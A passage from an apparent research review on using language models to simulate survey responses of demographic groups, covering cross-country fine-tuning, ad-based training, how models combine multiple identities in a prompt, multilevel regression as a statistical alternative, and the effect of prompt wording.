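Training on more data might still help, but with diminishing returns. A random quarter of SubPOP gave the three smaller models 72 to 78 percent of the improvement they got from the full set. The researchers estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data as the full set to reduce its distance from 0.096 to 0.07. But they varied the number of examples, not the number of groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on 100 groups would improve predictions for unseen groups more than training on 22.

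### New countries, with the wrong country as a control

*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training carries over to unseen countries. The researchers fine-tuned seven open models on World Values Survey answers from 46 countries, none of them African, and tested them on eight African countries and a set of medium-income countries from several continents. Their training method resembles SubPOP's, with the same loss and answers read from letter probabilities.

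The control replaces the country in each test prompt with a random one, but still compares the model's answers with those of people from the original country. For example, a prompt about Kenya might instead ask how someone from Peru would answer, and the researchers would still compare the result with Kenyans' answers. If the fine-tuned model does nearly as well with the random countries as with the correct ones, most of what it learned does not depend on the country.

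The next table gives the average similarity to the human answers over all five test sets. Similarity is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher is better. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the improvement remains when the prompt names a random country.

| Model | Untrained, right country | Fine-tuned, random country | Fine-tuned, right country | Gain that remains with a random country |
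|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 68% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.819 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7B | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.801 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 14B | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.826 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 32B | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.822 | 79% |

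About half to nine tenths of the improvement did not require the right country. The models started anywhere from 0.613 to 0.765, but with random countries they all ended up between 0.786 and 0.796. Training seems to have brought every model to about the same general competence at answering the survey, with those that started lowest gaining the most.

These shares may understate the general part, because the control prompts named a random country. A model that uses the country in its prompt will do worse when that country is wrong, so a fine-tuned model whose prompt named no country might have done better than the control.

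Still, naming the right country raised similarity for every fine-tuned model, by 0.015 to 0.037. Before training, it made almost no difference for most of the models and added at most 0.014. So fine-tuning taught the models to use the country's name better, as Suh and colleagues found for education, though most of the gain came from something else. One of the five test sets uses training countries, but leaving it out hardly changes the results. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the general share would be 81 percent instead of 82.

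The Vicuna and Llama models had more trouble with new questions than with new countries. The instruction-tuned Llama model scored 0.881 for unseen African countries on questions it had trained on, but only 0.777 for its training countries on new questions. It scored 0.783 for the African countries on new questions, so the unfamiliar countries added no difficulty. On a known question, the model has already learned how people in 46 other countries answered, and their average is often a good guess for a new country. The three Qwen models did not show this pattern.

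The results also held on a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes. But the answers from all seven models, trained or not, varied less from country to country than real people's do, and the researchers advise against relying on such simulations yet.

Training a model for a country also does not necessarily improve its answers for groups within that country. *Population Fidelity* (2026) scored models on how faithfully they represent populations and subgroups. Fine-tuning for Germany improved the score in 42.5 percent of subgroup comparisons, and fine-tuning for Mexico in 40.8 percent. Within the target country, each fine-tuning improved the score in only 18 of 48 comparisons. The models already matched the average answers of most subgroups fairly well. Their main weakness was the structure of the answers within a group, which fine-tuning did not fix.

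### Learning from what people click on

Survey answers are expensive to collect, but advertising platforms already record how people respond to millions of messages. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used this behaviour as training data. It drew on about 1.5 million adverts from Meta's public library, which reports the region, age and gender of the people who saw each one. Larger groups see more adverts, so the researchers adjusted for each group's size in the US census to estimate which groups were most interested.

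They first checked whether groups that respond to similar adverts also hold similar opinions. The correlation between similarity in advert responses and similarity in Pew answers was 0.87 for pairs of regions and 0.65 for pairs of groups defined by age and gender. They then built 50 million training examples from four tasks. The model had to write an advert for a given audience, predict which audience an advert would attract, adapt an advert from one audience to another, or improve a weak advert.

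The training data contains no survey answers and no information about income, education or political party, so groups defined by these attributes test whether training carries over to new attributes. Results on OpinionQA are reported as two scores out of 100. Representativeness measures how well the model's answers match those of the US public, and steerability measures how well they match those of a group named in the prompt.

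| Llama-2-chat model | Representativeness before and after | Change | Steerability before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 86.18 → 88.43 | +2.25 | 79.18 → 81.98 | +2.80 |
| 13B | 84.29 → 89.44 | +5.15 | 81.35 → 83.53 | +2.18 |
| 70B | 88.83 → 89.95 | +1.12 | 82.28 → 83.31 | +1.03 |

The paper concludes that the models generalise well across nine attributes. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because the match with the general public improved about as much as the match with named groups, and considerably more for the 13B model. Both changes could have happened because the models got better at answering surveys in general. The steerability scores also average in regions, ages and genders, so they don't isolate the new attributes.

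The models' answers for other countries also improved, although the training adverts targeted people in the United States. On GlobalOpinionQA, the 7B model's average similarity rose from 83.6 to 86.69. The researchers attribute this to the cultural diversity of American audiences. They may be right, but to rule out a general improvement they would need a test with random country names, like the one Cao and colleagues used.

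Adverts are also an imperfect record of interest, because who sees an advert depends partly on whom the advertiser targeted. Adjusting for population size doesn't remove that effect. A model trained on such data could learn what advertisers expect young women in Texas to like, as well as what those women do like.

### Preferences that the model was not trained on

The closest experiment to training on free-text group descriptions uses descriptions of preferences, such as "risk-taking" or "collaborative". In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a model on pairs of opposite preferences. For the same scenario, the model learns to choose one response when the prompt describes a risk-taking person and another when it describes a risk-averse one. The training adds up the errors for both descriptions, so the model can't succeed by always favouring the same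 kind of response.

Training a model on only one of two opposite preferences can make it worse at the other. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B chose a suitable response 48 percent of the time for the first preference in each pair and 64 percent of the time for its opposite. Ordinary fine-tuning on the first preference raised its score on that preference to 85 percent but lowered its score on the opposite to 35 percent. With paired training, it scored 88 percent on the first and 82 percent on the opposite. A larger Qwen model showed a similar drop after one-sided training, but Llama-3.1-8B improved on both preferences even when trained on only one.

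The researchers aim to generalise to "unseen or mixed preferences" and support this with a mathematical bound. They assume that each preference corresponds to a point in a space and that a person's preferences form a smooth region within it. With high probability, the expected error for any preference in that region is then at most

largest training error + Lε + √(log(2M/δ) / 2n)

Here ε is the greatest distance from any preference in the region to the nearest trained one, and L is the fastest rate at which the error can change with that distance. M is the number of trained preferences, n the number of examples for each, and δ the probability that the bound fails. With two trained preferences, 1,000 examples of each and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.05. The bound therefore depends almost entirely on Lε, which is small only if the new preference is close to one the model has trained on.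 Errors lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative when it exceeds 1, as it can for a distant preference.

This makes sense for groups that fall between those in the training data. Someone who is moderately cautious lies between the risk-taking and risk-averse examples, much as an associate's degree lies between two trained education levels. It doesn't help with a different kind of preference. A model trained on one of four types of preference (attitudes to risk, competition, waiting for rewards, and intuitive decisions) did best on that type and did not generalise well to the others. Training on several types gave more balanced results, but the model had then already seen those types.

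The experiment also doesn't involve any group of real people. For a risk-averse description, for example, the correct response is the one the dataset labels as risk-averse, and there is no survey data on how many cautious people would choose it. The experiment can test whether a model follows a description, but not whether the resulting opinions match those of real people.

### Learning from a few of the group's answers

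If a description isn't enough, a researcher can give the model some of the new group's answers. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) trained a model to learn quickly from such answers. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and adds a separate preference module, a transformer (the kind of neural network language models use).

 

The language model turns each survey question, joined to one of its answer options, into a list of numbers x, and y is the share of the group that chose that option. The preference module receives some complete pairs (x, y) from one group, along with other questions for which y is missing, and predicts the missing shares. It can compare the complete pairs with one another, but it predicts each missing share from those pairs alone. The order of the pairs does not affect the predictions.

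During training, the program repeatedly picks a group, randomly splits that group's answers into known and missing ones, and adjusts the module to assign higher probability to the missing ones. This trains the module to infer a group's opinions from a sample of them. For a new group, the module needs some of that group's answers but no further training.

Zhao and colleagues trained the module on 40, 60 or 80 percent of OpinionQA's 22 groups and tested it on the rest. For each test group, the module received 15 or 20 examples of the group's preferences, depending on the language model. Its alignment score averaged 7.1 percent higher than that of the closest competitor, a language model fine-tuned to learn from examples in the same way. With 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA, it scored 8.4 percent higher than the second-best method. Results improved when the module trained on more groups.

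The module was not trained on the test groups, but it was given answers from them at test time, so the result is weak evidence on whether a model can work from a description alone. The result could also partly reflect general learning about how Americans usually answer each question, since the training groups answered the same questions as the test groups. The baselines did not include a simple average of the training groups' answers, which would have helped test this. In an example about climate change, the module's predictions shifted in the right direction for groups such as Hindus, which suggests that it used their answers, but one question can't show how common this is.

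For shift workers who care for a parent, this approach would require survey answers from them to 15 or 20 questions. Even a large general survey would include only a few dozen of them, so the module would be trained on very noisy examples. These examples would at least come from the people it was meant to represent.

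## What happens when a description combines several identities?

Shift workers who care for a parent are hard to find because they must meet two conditions at once. The same problem affects much more familiar groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that a single wave of Pew's American Trends Panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans. If half of them support a policy, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Adding a third condition, such as being under 30, would leave only a handful of people.

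Synthetic perspectives are most promising for descriptions that combine identities, because a model can answer for a thousand Black Republicans as easily as for a thousand Republicans, and at the same cost. But the answers are useful only if the model takes both parts of the description into account, and most tests can't show whether it does. Researchers usually test one attribute at a time, or measure how far the model's answers for a combination are from the real group's. Wu and colleagues' check of the groups in Demographic Pluralism measured only this distance. A model that ignored half of the description could still come close to the real group's answers if that half made little difference to them.

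### The additive rule

To recognise a model that uses both identities, we need to know what answer it should give. The simplest assumption is that each identity shifts opinion by the same amount in a combination as it does alone:

p(A and B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(population)

Suppose 50 percent of the population supports a policy, as do 60 percent of group A and 35 percent of group B. Support is 10 points above average in A and 15 points below average in B, so among people who belong to both groups it should be 50 + 10 − 15 = 45 percent. A collapsed model, which answers as if the prompt had named only one of the groups, would give an estimate near 60 or 35 percent.

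The rule may not hold for real people. Black Republicans, for example, might hold views that can't be predicted from the views of Black Americans and of Republicans. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested the rule on 15 waves of the Pew panel from 2017 to 2021, using real answers from every group that combined two or three attributes and had at least 20 respondents. For pairs with at least 100 respondents, they calculated how much weight each single-group shift needs to reproduce the pair's shift. Perfect addition would give each group a weight of 1, and the median weights were both 0.95.

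Real groups also differed more from the population when they were defined by more attributes. After correction for sampling noise, their squared distance from the population was 2.5 times as large with three attributes as with one. We would expect this if the attributes' shifts add up, and pairs of attributes moved groups no further from the population than the additive rule predicts.

The result covers the shares of Americans who chose each survey option, so it doesn't contradict legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality, which she introduced to describe forms of discrimination that are more than the sum of racism and sexism. People who belong to two groups can experience something that neither group experiences separately and still answer poll questions roughly as the rule predicts.

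### A contest between one identity and the sum

Rennard and Xypolopoulos then tested eight models, from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each prompt described a group by one, two or three of seven attributes (age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education) and asked the model to distribute 1,000 imaginary members of the group across the answer options. With the additional checks, this produced 21 million simulated answer distributions. They ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on only two of the 15 waves to limit costs.

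The test uses the model's errors, which can show which part of the description it used. Suppose a question has three options. For group A, the model overestimates "support" by 10 points and underestimates "neutral" by 10. For group B, it overestimates "oppose" by 10 points and underestimates "neutral" by 10. A model that uses both identities should make both errors when the prompt names both groups.

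| | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error for A alone | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Error for B alone | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Sum of the two errors | +10 | −20 | +10 |
| Error for A and B together | +9 | −11 | +2 |

The researchers compare the last row with the others using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of errors point in the same direction, whatever their size. In this example the similarity is 0.99 with A's errors, 0.64 with B's and 0.94 with the sum. A's errors alone are the best match, so this example counts as a win for a single identity.

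When a description combined two identities, GPT-4o-mini's errors were closer to its errors for one of the identities alone than to the sum of its errors for both in 78.4 percent of cases. This figure means little by itself because the comparison favours single identities. The sum has to match better than either identity alone, and random variation in the model's answers can make one of the two match better by chance.

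To measure this advantage, the researchers constructed artificial cases in which they knew how the errors combined. They took GPT-4o-mini's real errors for single groups, combined them either by adding them or by keeping only the larger (collapse), and then applied noise from repeated runs of the model. One identity still won 40.3 percent of the contests under addition, and it won 84.3 percent instead of 100 under collapse. The observed 78.4 percent is therefore (78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 87 percent of the way from addition to collapse.

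The next table gives the results for all eight models. The index runs from 0 for perfect addition to 1 for complete collapse. Here the researchers calibrated it with each model's own noise, which slightly changes the value for GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Pairs: one identity matches best | Index for pairs | Triples: full sum matches best | Index for triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.1% | 0.90 | 8.9% | 0.94 |
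| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 0.83 | 8.6% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 0.86 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 8.6% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 0.86 | 7.8% | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.3% | 0.84 | 9.2% | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 0.95 | 10.0% | 0.94 |

For groups with three attributes, the full sum is compared with three single identities and three pairs. It was the best match in 8 to 10 percent of cases, compared with an expected 67.2 percent for a model that added the identities perfectly and 6.6 percent for a collapsed model. The best match was usually a pair, and in about a third of cases it was a single identity. Adding a third attribute to the prompt therefore made almost no difference.

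### Is the collapse real?

A weakness of this test is that the models also make large errors about the average American. These errors are part of both A's errors and B's, so the sum counts them twice, although they should appear only once in the errors for the pair. When the researchers subtracted the duplicate, the indices for pairs ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, almost the same as before.

Running the contest on shifts away from the population's answers removes this problem and allows a direct comparison with real people. Among pairs with at least 100 respondents, the sum was the best match for the real shift in 44.4 percent of cases. If the shifts added perfectly, that figure would have been 49.3 percent at these sample sizes. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum was the best match in only 9.3 percent of cases, when 29.7 percent was attainable.

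The paper's idea that models have an "identity budget" has weaker support. It rests partly on the finding that the weights on A and B add up to about 1 for the models and 1.83 for real people. But the human weights describe shifts from the population, while the model weights describe errors. Because the models' errors about the average American are so large, even a model that added perfectly could get weights that total much less than 2. The larger of the models' two weights typically made up 88 percent of the total, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that one identity dominated.

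Changing the prompt or the way answers were collected did not stop one identity from dominating. One identity dominated in 75 to 83 percent of cases when the model answered as one person at a time, or when the researchers read the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. Telling GPT-4o-mini to integrate both identities changed its rate from 79.4 to 79.5 percent, and asking it to reason step by step gave 79.0 percent. With the same two instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 79.7 percent to 83.1 and 85.5 percent, respectively. When the researchers reversed the order of the attributes, Gemma-2-9B kept the same attribute in 76 percent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88 percent, so the models were not simply keeping whichever came first.

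### Which identity does the model drop?

If a model uses only one identity, it should at least use the one that matters more for the question. For each pair, Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked whether the model kept the identity whose real group differed more from the population. The model did so in 53 to 58 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 52 percent by chance.

The models underrepresented race and religion the most, which shift real opinion more than the other attributes do. The five models tested on everything kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than its real importance warranted, and religion 5 points less often. They kept gender, which matters least in the real data, 12.5 points too often. Even in the survey wave about racial issues, the models kept race 11.4 points too rarely.

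The paper describes this as suppression of sensitive attributes. However, a model that chose between attributes at random would also keep important ones too rarely and unimportant ones too often. Random choice could also produce the pattern found in GPT-4o-mini, which kept "Black" 19 points too rarely and "White" 16 points too often. White Americans are the majority, so their answers are close to the national average and "White" is seldom the more important half of a description.

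The comparison that doesn't involve human answers gives better evidence of a bias. The researchers checked which single group a model's answers for a pair most resembled. It was the racial group in 39 percent of the pairs that included race, and the religious group in 35 percent of the pairs that included religion. Random choice would have given 50 percent for each. The models therefore seem to favour other attributes over these two, but part of the deficit comes from choosing almost at random.

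Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared base models with their post-trained versions to test whether companies train their assistants to avoid race and religion. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, race already survived 10.8 points too rarely and religion 5.3 points too rarely. Post-training changed these figures by less than a point, and Mistral-7B gave similar results. In these two open models, the deficit must therefore come from earlier training. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can run the same test on their models, because the base versions aren't public.

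These experiments can't show whether a model lacks information about the dropped attribute or has it and doesn't use it. Robbani's measurements inside Mistral-7B suggest that both happen. The model's internal arrangement of groups defined by race and religion matched real opinion poorly and depended heavily on the prompt's wording. At the place in the model where the correlation was strongest, it was 0.16 for one form of the prompt and 0.45 for another. Robbani found the same weakness in three versions of another small model, Qwen3-8B. Race with religion was the only one of the six attribute pairs whose match with real opinion could have been due to chance in all three versions.

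### Collapse is not the same as inaccuracy

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether the models get combinations wrong because they collapse. They applied the additive rule themselves, once to each model's own answers for single groups and once to the real answers of those groups. The table shows the average total variation from the real answers of pairs.

| Prediction for a pair | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
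|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer for the pair | 0.238 | 0.296 | 0.345 |
| Sum of its own single-group answers | 0.247 | 0.322 | 0.358 |
| Sum of real single-group answers | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.061 |

Adding together the models' own answers for each single group made the predictions slightly worse, so combining identities perfectly would not make the models more accurate. When the same rule used real single-group answers instead, GPT-4o-mini's error fell by about three quarters. The error therefore comes mostly from the models' inaccurate answers for each group separately.

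The error of 0.062 is a little too low. The real answers of Black Americans and of Republicans include those of the Black Republicans whom the rule is supposed to predict, so the prediction and the target share some sampling noise. When the researchers calculated the prediction and the target from separate halves of the respondents, the error was 0.106, which is still less than the 0.134 expected between two random halves of the same group.

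GPT-4o-mini was also inaccurate for groups with one attribute, where there is nothing to combine. Its average error for these groups was 0.212, or 0.168 after allowing for the answers it wrongly assigned to "Refused". Real groups with one attribute typically differ from the whole population by only 0.04 to 0.09, so using the real national answers for every group would have been much more accurate.

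More capable models do better on this problem but not on collapse. In the two waves where GPT-5.5 was tested, its error was 34 to 38 percent lower than GPT-4o-mini's, yet one identity dominated about as often. Collapse currently does little harm to accuracy because the answers that models fail to combine are wrong anyway. It will matter more as those answers improve. In the example with two groups, a model that had the true figures of 60 and 35 percent but used only one of them would miss the correct 45 percent by 15 or 10 points.

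### Are unusual combinations harder to simulate?

Some combinations of identities seem to conflict. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely, as with a liberal who supports higher military spending. In the Pew data they analysed, 44.5 percent of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side.

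The researchers took 60 stances on politics, race and gender from Pew surveys and paired each one first with a group that tends to hold it, then with the opposite group. For example, "supports higher military spending" was paired with conservatives and then with liberals. Seven models wrote 50 statements from the point of view of each resulting persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the stance in the prompt or its opposite. GPT-4's judgments closely matched those of human raters.

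| Topic of the stance | Stance alone | With a group that tends to hold it | With the opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Unusual combinations lowered the share of statements that supported the requested stance by 9.7 percentage points, averaged over the models. Adding a group that fit the stance made almost no difference, but adding the opposite group led the models to contradict the prompt more often. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which followed the prompts most closely, supported the requested political stance every time for fitting groups and 83.5 percent of the time for opposite ones.

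Rennard and Xypolopoulos dispute that unusual combinations are harder. When they used only groups with at least 100 respondents, they found no significant relationship between how unusual a combination was and how badly the models did. Without this restriction, the models' errors were largest for rare groups such as Republican atheists. But surveys contain few Republican atheists, and the researchers attribute 0.099 of the group's average error of 0.277 to sampling noise. The remaining 0.178 is less than the average for a typical combination.

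They suggest that noise may also explain earlier reports, including the one by Liu and colleagues. Noise explains their own raw data well, but it can't explain the 9.7-point difference that Liu and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues used survey answers only to choose the stances and groups. Their score depends on whether a statement supports the stance in the prompt, not on the answers of a small sample of real liberals.

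The two studies can both be right because they tested different things. In the study of Black Republicans, the prompt combines two group memberships and the model has to infer the opinions. In the other study, the prompt states the opinion and the model only has to follow it. If the prompt says "liberal" and "supports higher military spending" and the model generates an argument for cuts, the output disregards one of the two facts. This looks more like another case of collapse than a separate problem with rare people. However, Liu and colleagues tested models that are now old, and newer ones may follow explicit stances better.

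### An audit that found mostly addition

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *LLM GerryMandering*. They wrote descriptions of 10,000 imaginary Indians, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic class, religion and caste. Thirteen open models and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated each person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, empathy, anxiety and depression, such as "This person is the life of the party."

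The study looked for combinations that models treat differently than their separate identities would predict. Many earlier audits reported such an effect whenever a combination differed from a reference group by more than either of its identities did. Rahul and colleagues show that simply adding the separate effects can meet this criterion. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. A Muslim woman who gets both increases is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference, further than either identity alone, even though the combination has no additional effect. In artificial data with no such additional effects, the old criterion wrongly flagged 66 of 738 subgroups on average.

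Their own method fits a regression that gives each identity a separate effect, then adds these effects to predict each subgroup's average ratings and measures how far the actual ratings are from the prediction. To see how large this distance could be by chance, the researchers create 2,000 datasets that keep the separate effects but randomly reverse the sign of what the regression left unexplained for each persona. They count a subgroup as non-additive only if its distance is large even compared with the largest distances in these datasets.

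On scores for nine traits, an average of 22 of the 738 subgroups (3.0 percent) in each open model differed from the sum of their labels' separate effects. On individual items, the figure was 7.5 percent. A third of the differences in trait scores involved gender identity combined with sexual orientation. For example, every open model rated queer transgender people as more extraverted than the two labels predicted. The shifts were small; on a 21-point anxiety scale, for example, a typical model rated this group 0.28 points lower than the labels predicted.

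The method could not test caste combined with economic class for many subgroups because they contained too few personas, so the 3.0 percent leaves out one of the most socially important combinations in India. The researchers tested this combination separately by changing only the caste and class labels in otherwise identical descriptions. In 12 of the 13 open models, changing a rich Brahmin to a poor working-class Dalit had an effect beyond the sum of the separate caste and class effects, with a pair of minor changes in age and class as the baseline.

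### Can both results be right?

Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that models rarely combine identities additively, while Rahul and colleagues found that they rarely combine them any other way. The most important difference between the studies is probably their prompts. The choice of models is unlikely to explain the conflicting results, since both studies included small Llama and Gemma models.

The American study measures an identity's effect with a prompt that names only that identity, while the Indian audit estimates it by regression on prompts that each name all six attributes. Suppose a model gives 60 percent for A alone and 35 percent for B alone, but ignores B whenever the prompt also says whether the person belongs to A. It then gives 60 percent for anyone described as in A and, say, 40 percent for anyone described as outside it. The American study would compare the 60 percent for someone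 in both groups with the expected 45 and count it as collapsed. The Indian audit's method would estimate no effect for B, correctly predict the 60 percent, and find nothing unusual.

A model that always neglected the same attributes would therefore appear perfectly additive in the Indian audit. This may well happen with race and religion, which lost to every other attribute in the American study. Rahul and colleagues also collected ratings for 1,000 personas with no identity, but none for personas with only one, so their data can't show whether an attribute loses its effect in a full description.

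The studies also treat small effects differently. The American contest always has a winner, even if the two explanations are almost equally good, and in about a third of cases the similarities were within 0.01 of each other. The Indian audit flags only departures large enough to stand out among 738 subgroups. When the researchers planted artificial departures of 0.4 standard deviations, the audit found between 38 and 53 percent of them, depending on the direction. At 0.8 standard deviations, it found at least 90 percent. If a model drops an identity that would have had only a small effect, the contest can count this as collapse while the audit misses it.

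Finally, personality ratings differ from political opinions, and the Indian audit had no human answers for comparison. The audit is good evidence that models seldom give combinations of identities special treatment, but it can't show that models represent those combinations correctly. The simplest test would be to run the same 82 items on personas with one identity each, then check whether the effects persist in the full descriptions.

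### The statistical alternative

Pollsters already use a method called multilevel regression and post-stratification to estimate the views of groups too small to survey reliably. A regression on survey data estimates how answers to a question vary with each recorded attribute. It uses all the respondents, so the thousands who are either Black or Republican help to estimate the views of the thirty who are both.

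"Multilevel" means that the regression adjusts how far it trusts each group's own data. Suppose addition predicts 45 percent support among people in both A and B, but 60 percent of the 30 in the survey are in favour. If real combinations typically depart from addition by about 5 points, the weight on the group's own answers is

n / (n + σ²/τ²) = 30 / (30 + 0.25/0.05²) = 30 / 130 = 0.23

Here n is the number of respondents, σ² is the variance of a single yes-or-no answer and τ is the typical departure. The estimate is 45 + 0.23 × 15 = 48.5 percent, much closer to the prediction than to the noisy 60. With 300 respondents, the weight would be 0.75 and the estimate about 56 percent. In practice, the regression usually adds effects on the log-odds scale, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100 percent. In the example, this changes the additive prediction only from 45 to 44.7 percent.

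Post-stratification uses these estimates to describe a larger population. It multiplies each combination's estimate by the number of people in the census with that combination, adds up the results and divides by the total number of people. This requires census counts for each combination, which Demographic Pluralism only approximates.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos argue that synthetic respondents should be tested against this method, and their finding that real opinions are nearly additive suggests that it would do well. They did not run it themselves, but their study includes a cruder version, the sum of real single-group answers. For pairs of groups, this sum was far more accurate than any model's answers.

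The statistical method works only if somebody has asked real people the question, and it can't write a perspective. If a survey has asked the question but reached only thirty Black Republicans, the regression is the better way to estimate their opinions, and a language model could at most suggest reasons for them. If nobody has asked the question, only the language model can produce an estimate, and the evidence gives little reason to trust that estimate for a combination of identities.

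Even the simple additive rule can sometimes predict a combined group's opinion without data on that group. Suppose one survey recorded who works shifts, another recorded who cares for a parent, and both asked whether employers should publish schedules two weeks ahead. If 60 percent of the public, 70 percent of shift workers and 64 percent of carers agree, the rule predicts 70 + 64 − 60 = 74 percent for shift workers who care for a parent. Nobody has tested whether opinions add up for these two attributes as they do for race and party, but a researcher could check the prediction with a modest sample of this group.

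## Do the effects of a description survive new questions, new wording and new models?

The additive rule uses only survey figures, so it predicts 74 percent support among shift workers who care for a parent, however a researcher describes them. A language model might predict 74 percent for "shift workers who care for a parent" but 62 percent for "people on rotating shifts who look after their mum or dad". That difference would come from the wording rather than from anything about the group.

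Two users will rarely describe a group in the same words, so any effect of wording is hard to avoid with free text. Researchers haven't agreed on how to choose a wording, and Williams and colleagues gave this as their reason for using one fixed template throughout. A fixed template makes a study easy to repeat but doesn't show whether another template would have changed the results.

The effect of rewording a prompt varies a lot. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tested three versions of a demographic prompt that contained the same information. One began "You are participating" and listed the demographics as bullet points, while another began "Imagine you are a person" and put them on a single line. A score for how well the simulated participants reproduced known human behaviour varied between versions by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points,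 depending on the model and the study. Switching between four designs for the simulated participants changed the score by 3.2 to 24.4 points. In three of the four comparisons, rewording had at least roughly half as much effect as switching designs.

Abels and colleagues, however, found that the wording of the instruction to answer as the persona had only a modest effect on their error. Including a hedge against broader associations in the sentences about a person's values had a larger effect. Without one, a model given the description that someone values tradition might also produce opinions about taxes or immigration that the person never expressed.

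### Nine ways to introduce the same person

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 studies that used personas and found that the prompts differed in two main ways. The first was how they assigned the role to the model. Most studies addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some used the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and only four used the interview form. The second was how they conveyed the person's demographics. Most used an explicit phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", some used a structured one ("a person of gender 'female'"), and only four used a name, such as "Ms. Garcia".

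Combining the three roles with the three ways of conveying demographics gives nine prompt types. The researchers wrote two phrasings of each and tested them on five open post-trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In two open-ended tasks, the models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender. In the closed task, they answered 100 OpinionQA questions for eight of these groups.

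One measure for the open-ended tasks was the number of marked words, meaning words that appear significantly more often in texts for one group than in texts for a reference group (White people or men). "Resilience" was a marked word for Black personas, for example. For the closed task, the researchers measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the group's real answers. The next table gives the estimated effect of using a name instead of an explicit phrase, and of using an interview instead of direct address, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

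| Model | Marked words: name | Marked words: interview | Opinion distance: name | Opinion distance: interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −14.2* | −11.6* | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.2* | −6.1* | +0.005* | −0.019* |
| OLMo-2-32B | −5.6* | −3.7* | −0.010* | −0.013* |
| OLMo-2-7B | −4.5* | −3.5* | +0.003 | −0.009* |
| Gemma-3-27B | −18.9* | −15.3* | +0.001 | −0.006* |

\* Statistically significant.

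Names and interviews both reduced marked words in every model. Switching between the two phrasings changed the count by less than two words, so the results don't depend on minor details of wording. The interview form also brought survey answers slightly closer to real ones in four of the five models. According to the paper's abstract, names improve alignment too, but they brought survey answers closer to real ones in only one model, moved them further away in another, and made no significant difference in the other three.

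The form of the prompt can change even the language of a model's output. When the prompt used the third person with an explicit phrase, 98.8 percent of the self-descriptions that OLMo-2-32B wrote for Hispanic personas were not in English, even though the prompt was entirely in English. When the prompt used a name or an interview, almost all of them were in English.

Fewer marked words don't necessarily mean a more accurate portrayal. A name may reduce stereotyping because the model doesn't connect it with the intended group. One model, for example, described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a name meant to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. The interview format also made models refuse or describe themselves as AIs more often. For some groups and prompts, Gemma-3-27B did so in every reply. The researchers removed these replies before counting marked words, and fewer words can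 reach statistical significance when there are fewer texts to compare.

The smallest model, OLMo-2-7B, did best on marked words, on the variety of its self-descriptions and on opinion distance. Its average distance from the real answers was about 0.13, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, was no closer to the real answers than random answers were for most prompts and groups. In 88 percent of cases it gave a single option a probability above 0.999, and real groups are rarely so unanimous. It was still good at identifying each group's most common answer, so its poor score for opinion distance partly reflects overconfidence, as with GPT-4's letter probabilities, and doesn't show that larger models have less information about groups.

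### Measuring the effect of one attribute

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests when the measured effects of a description on a model's answers can still be relied on after the questions, the prompt or the model changes.

They give a model two prompts that differ in one attribute and ask it to choose between options A and B. The persona effect is the resulting change in log odds:

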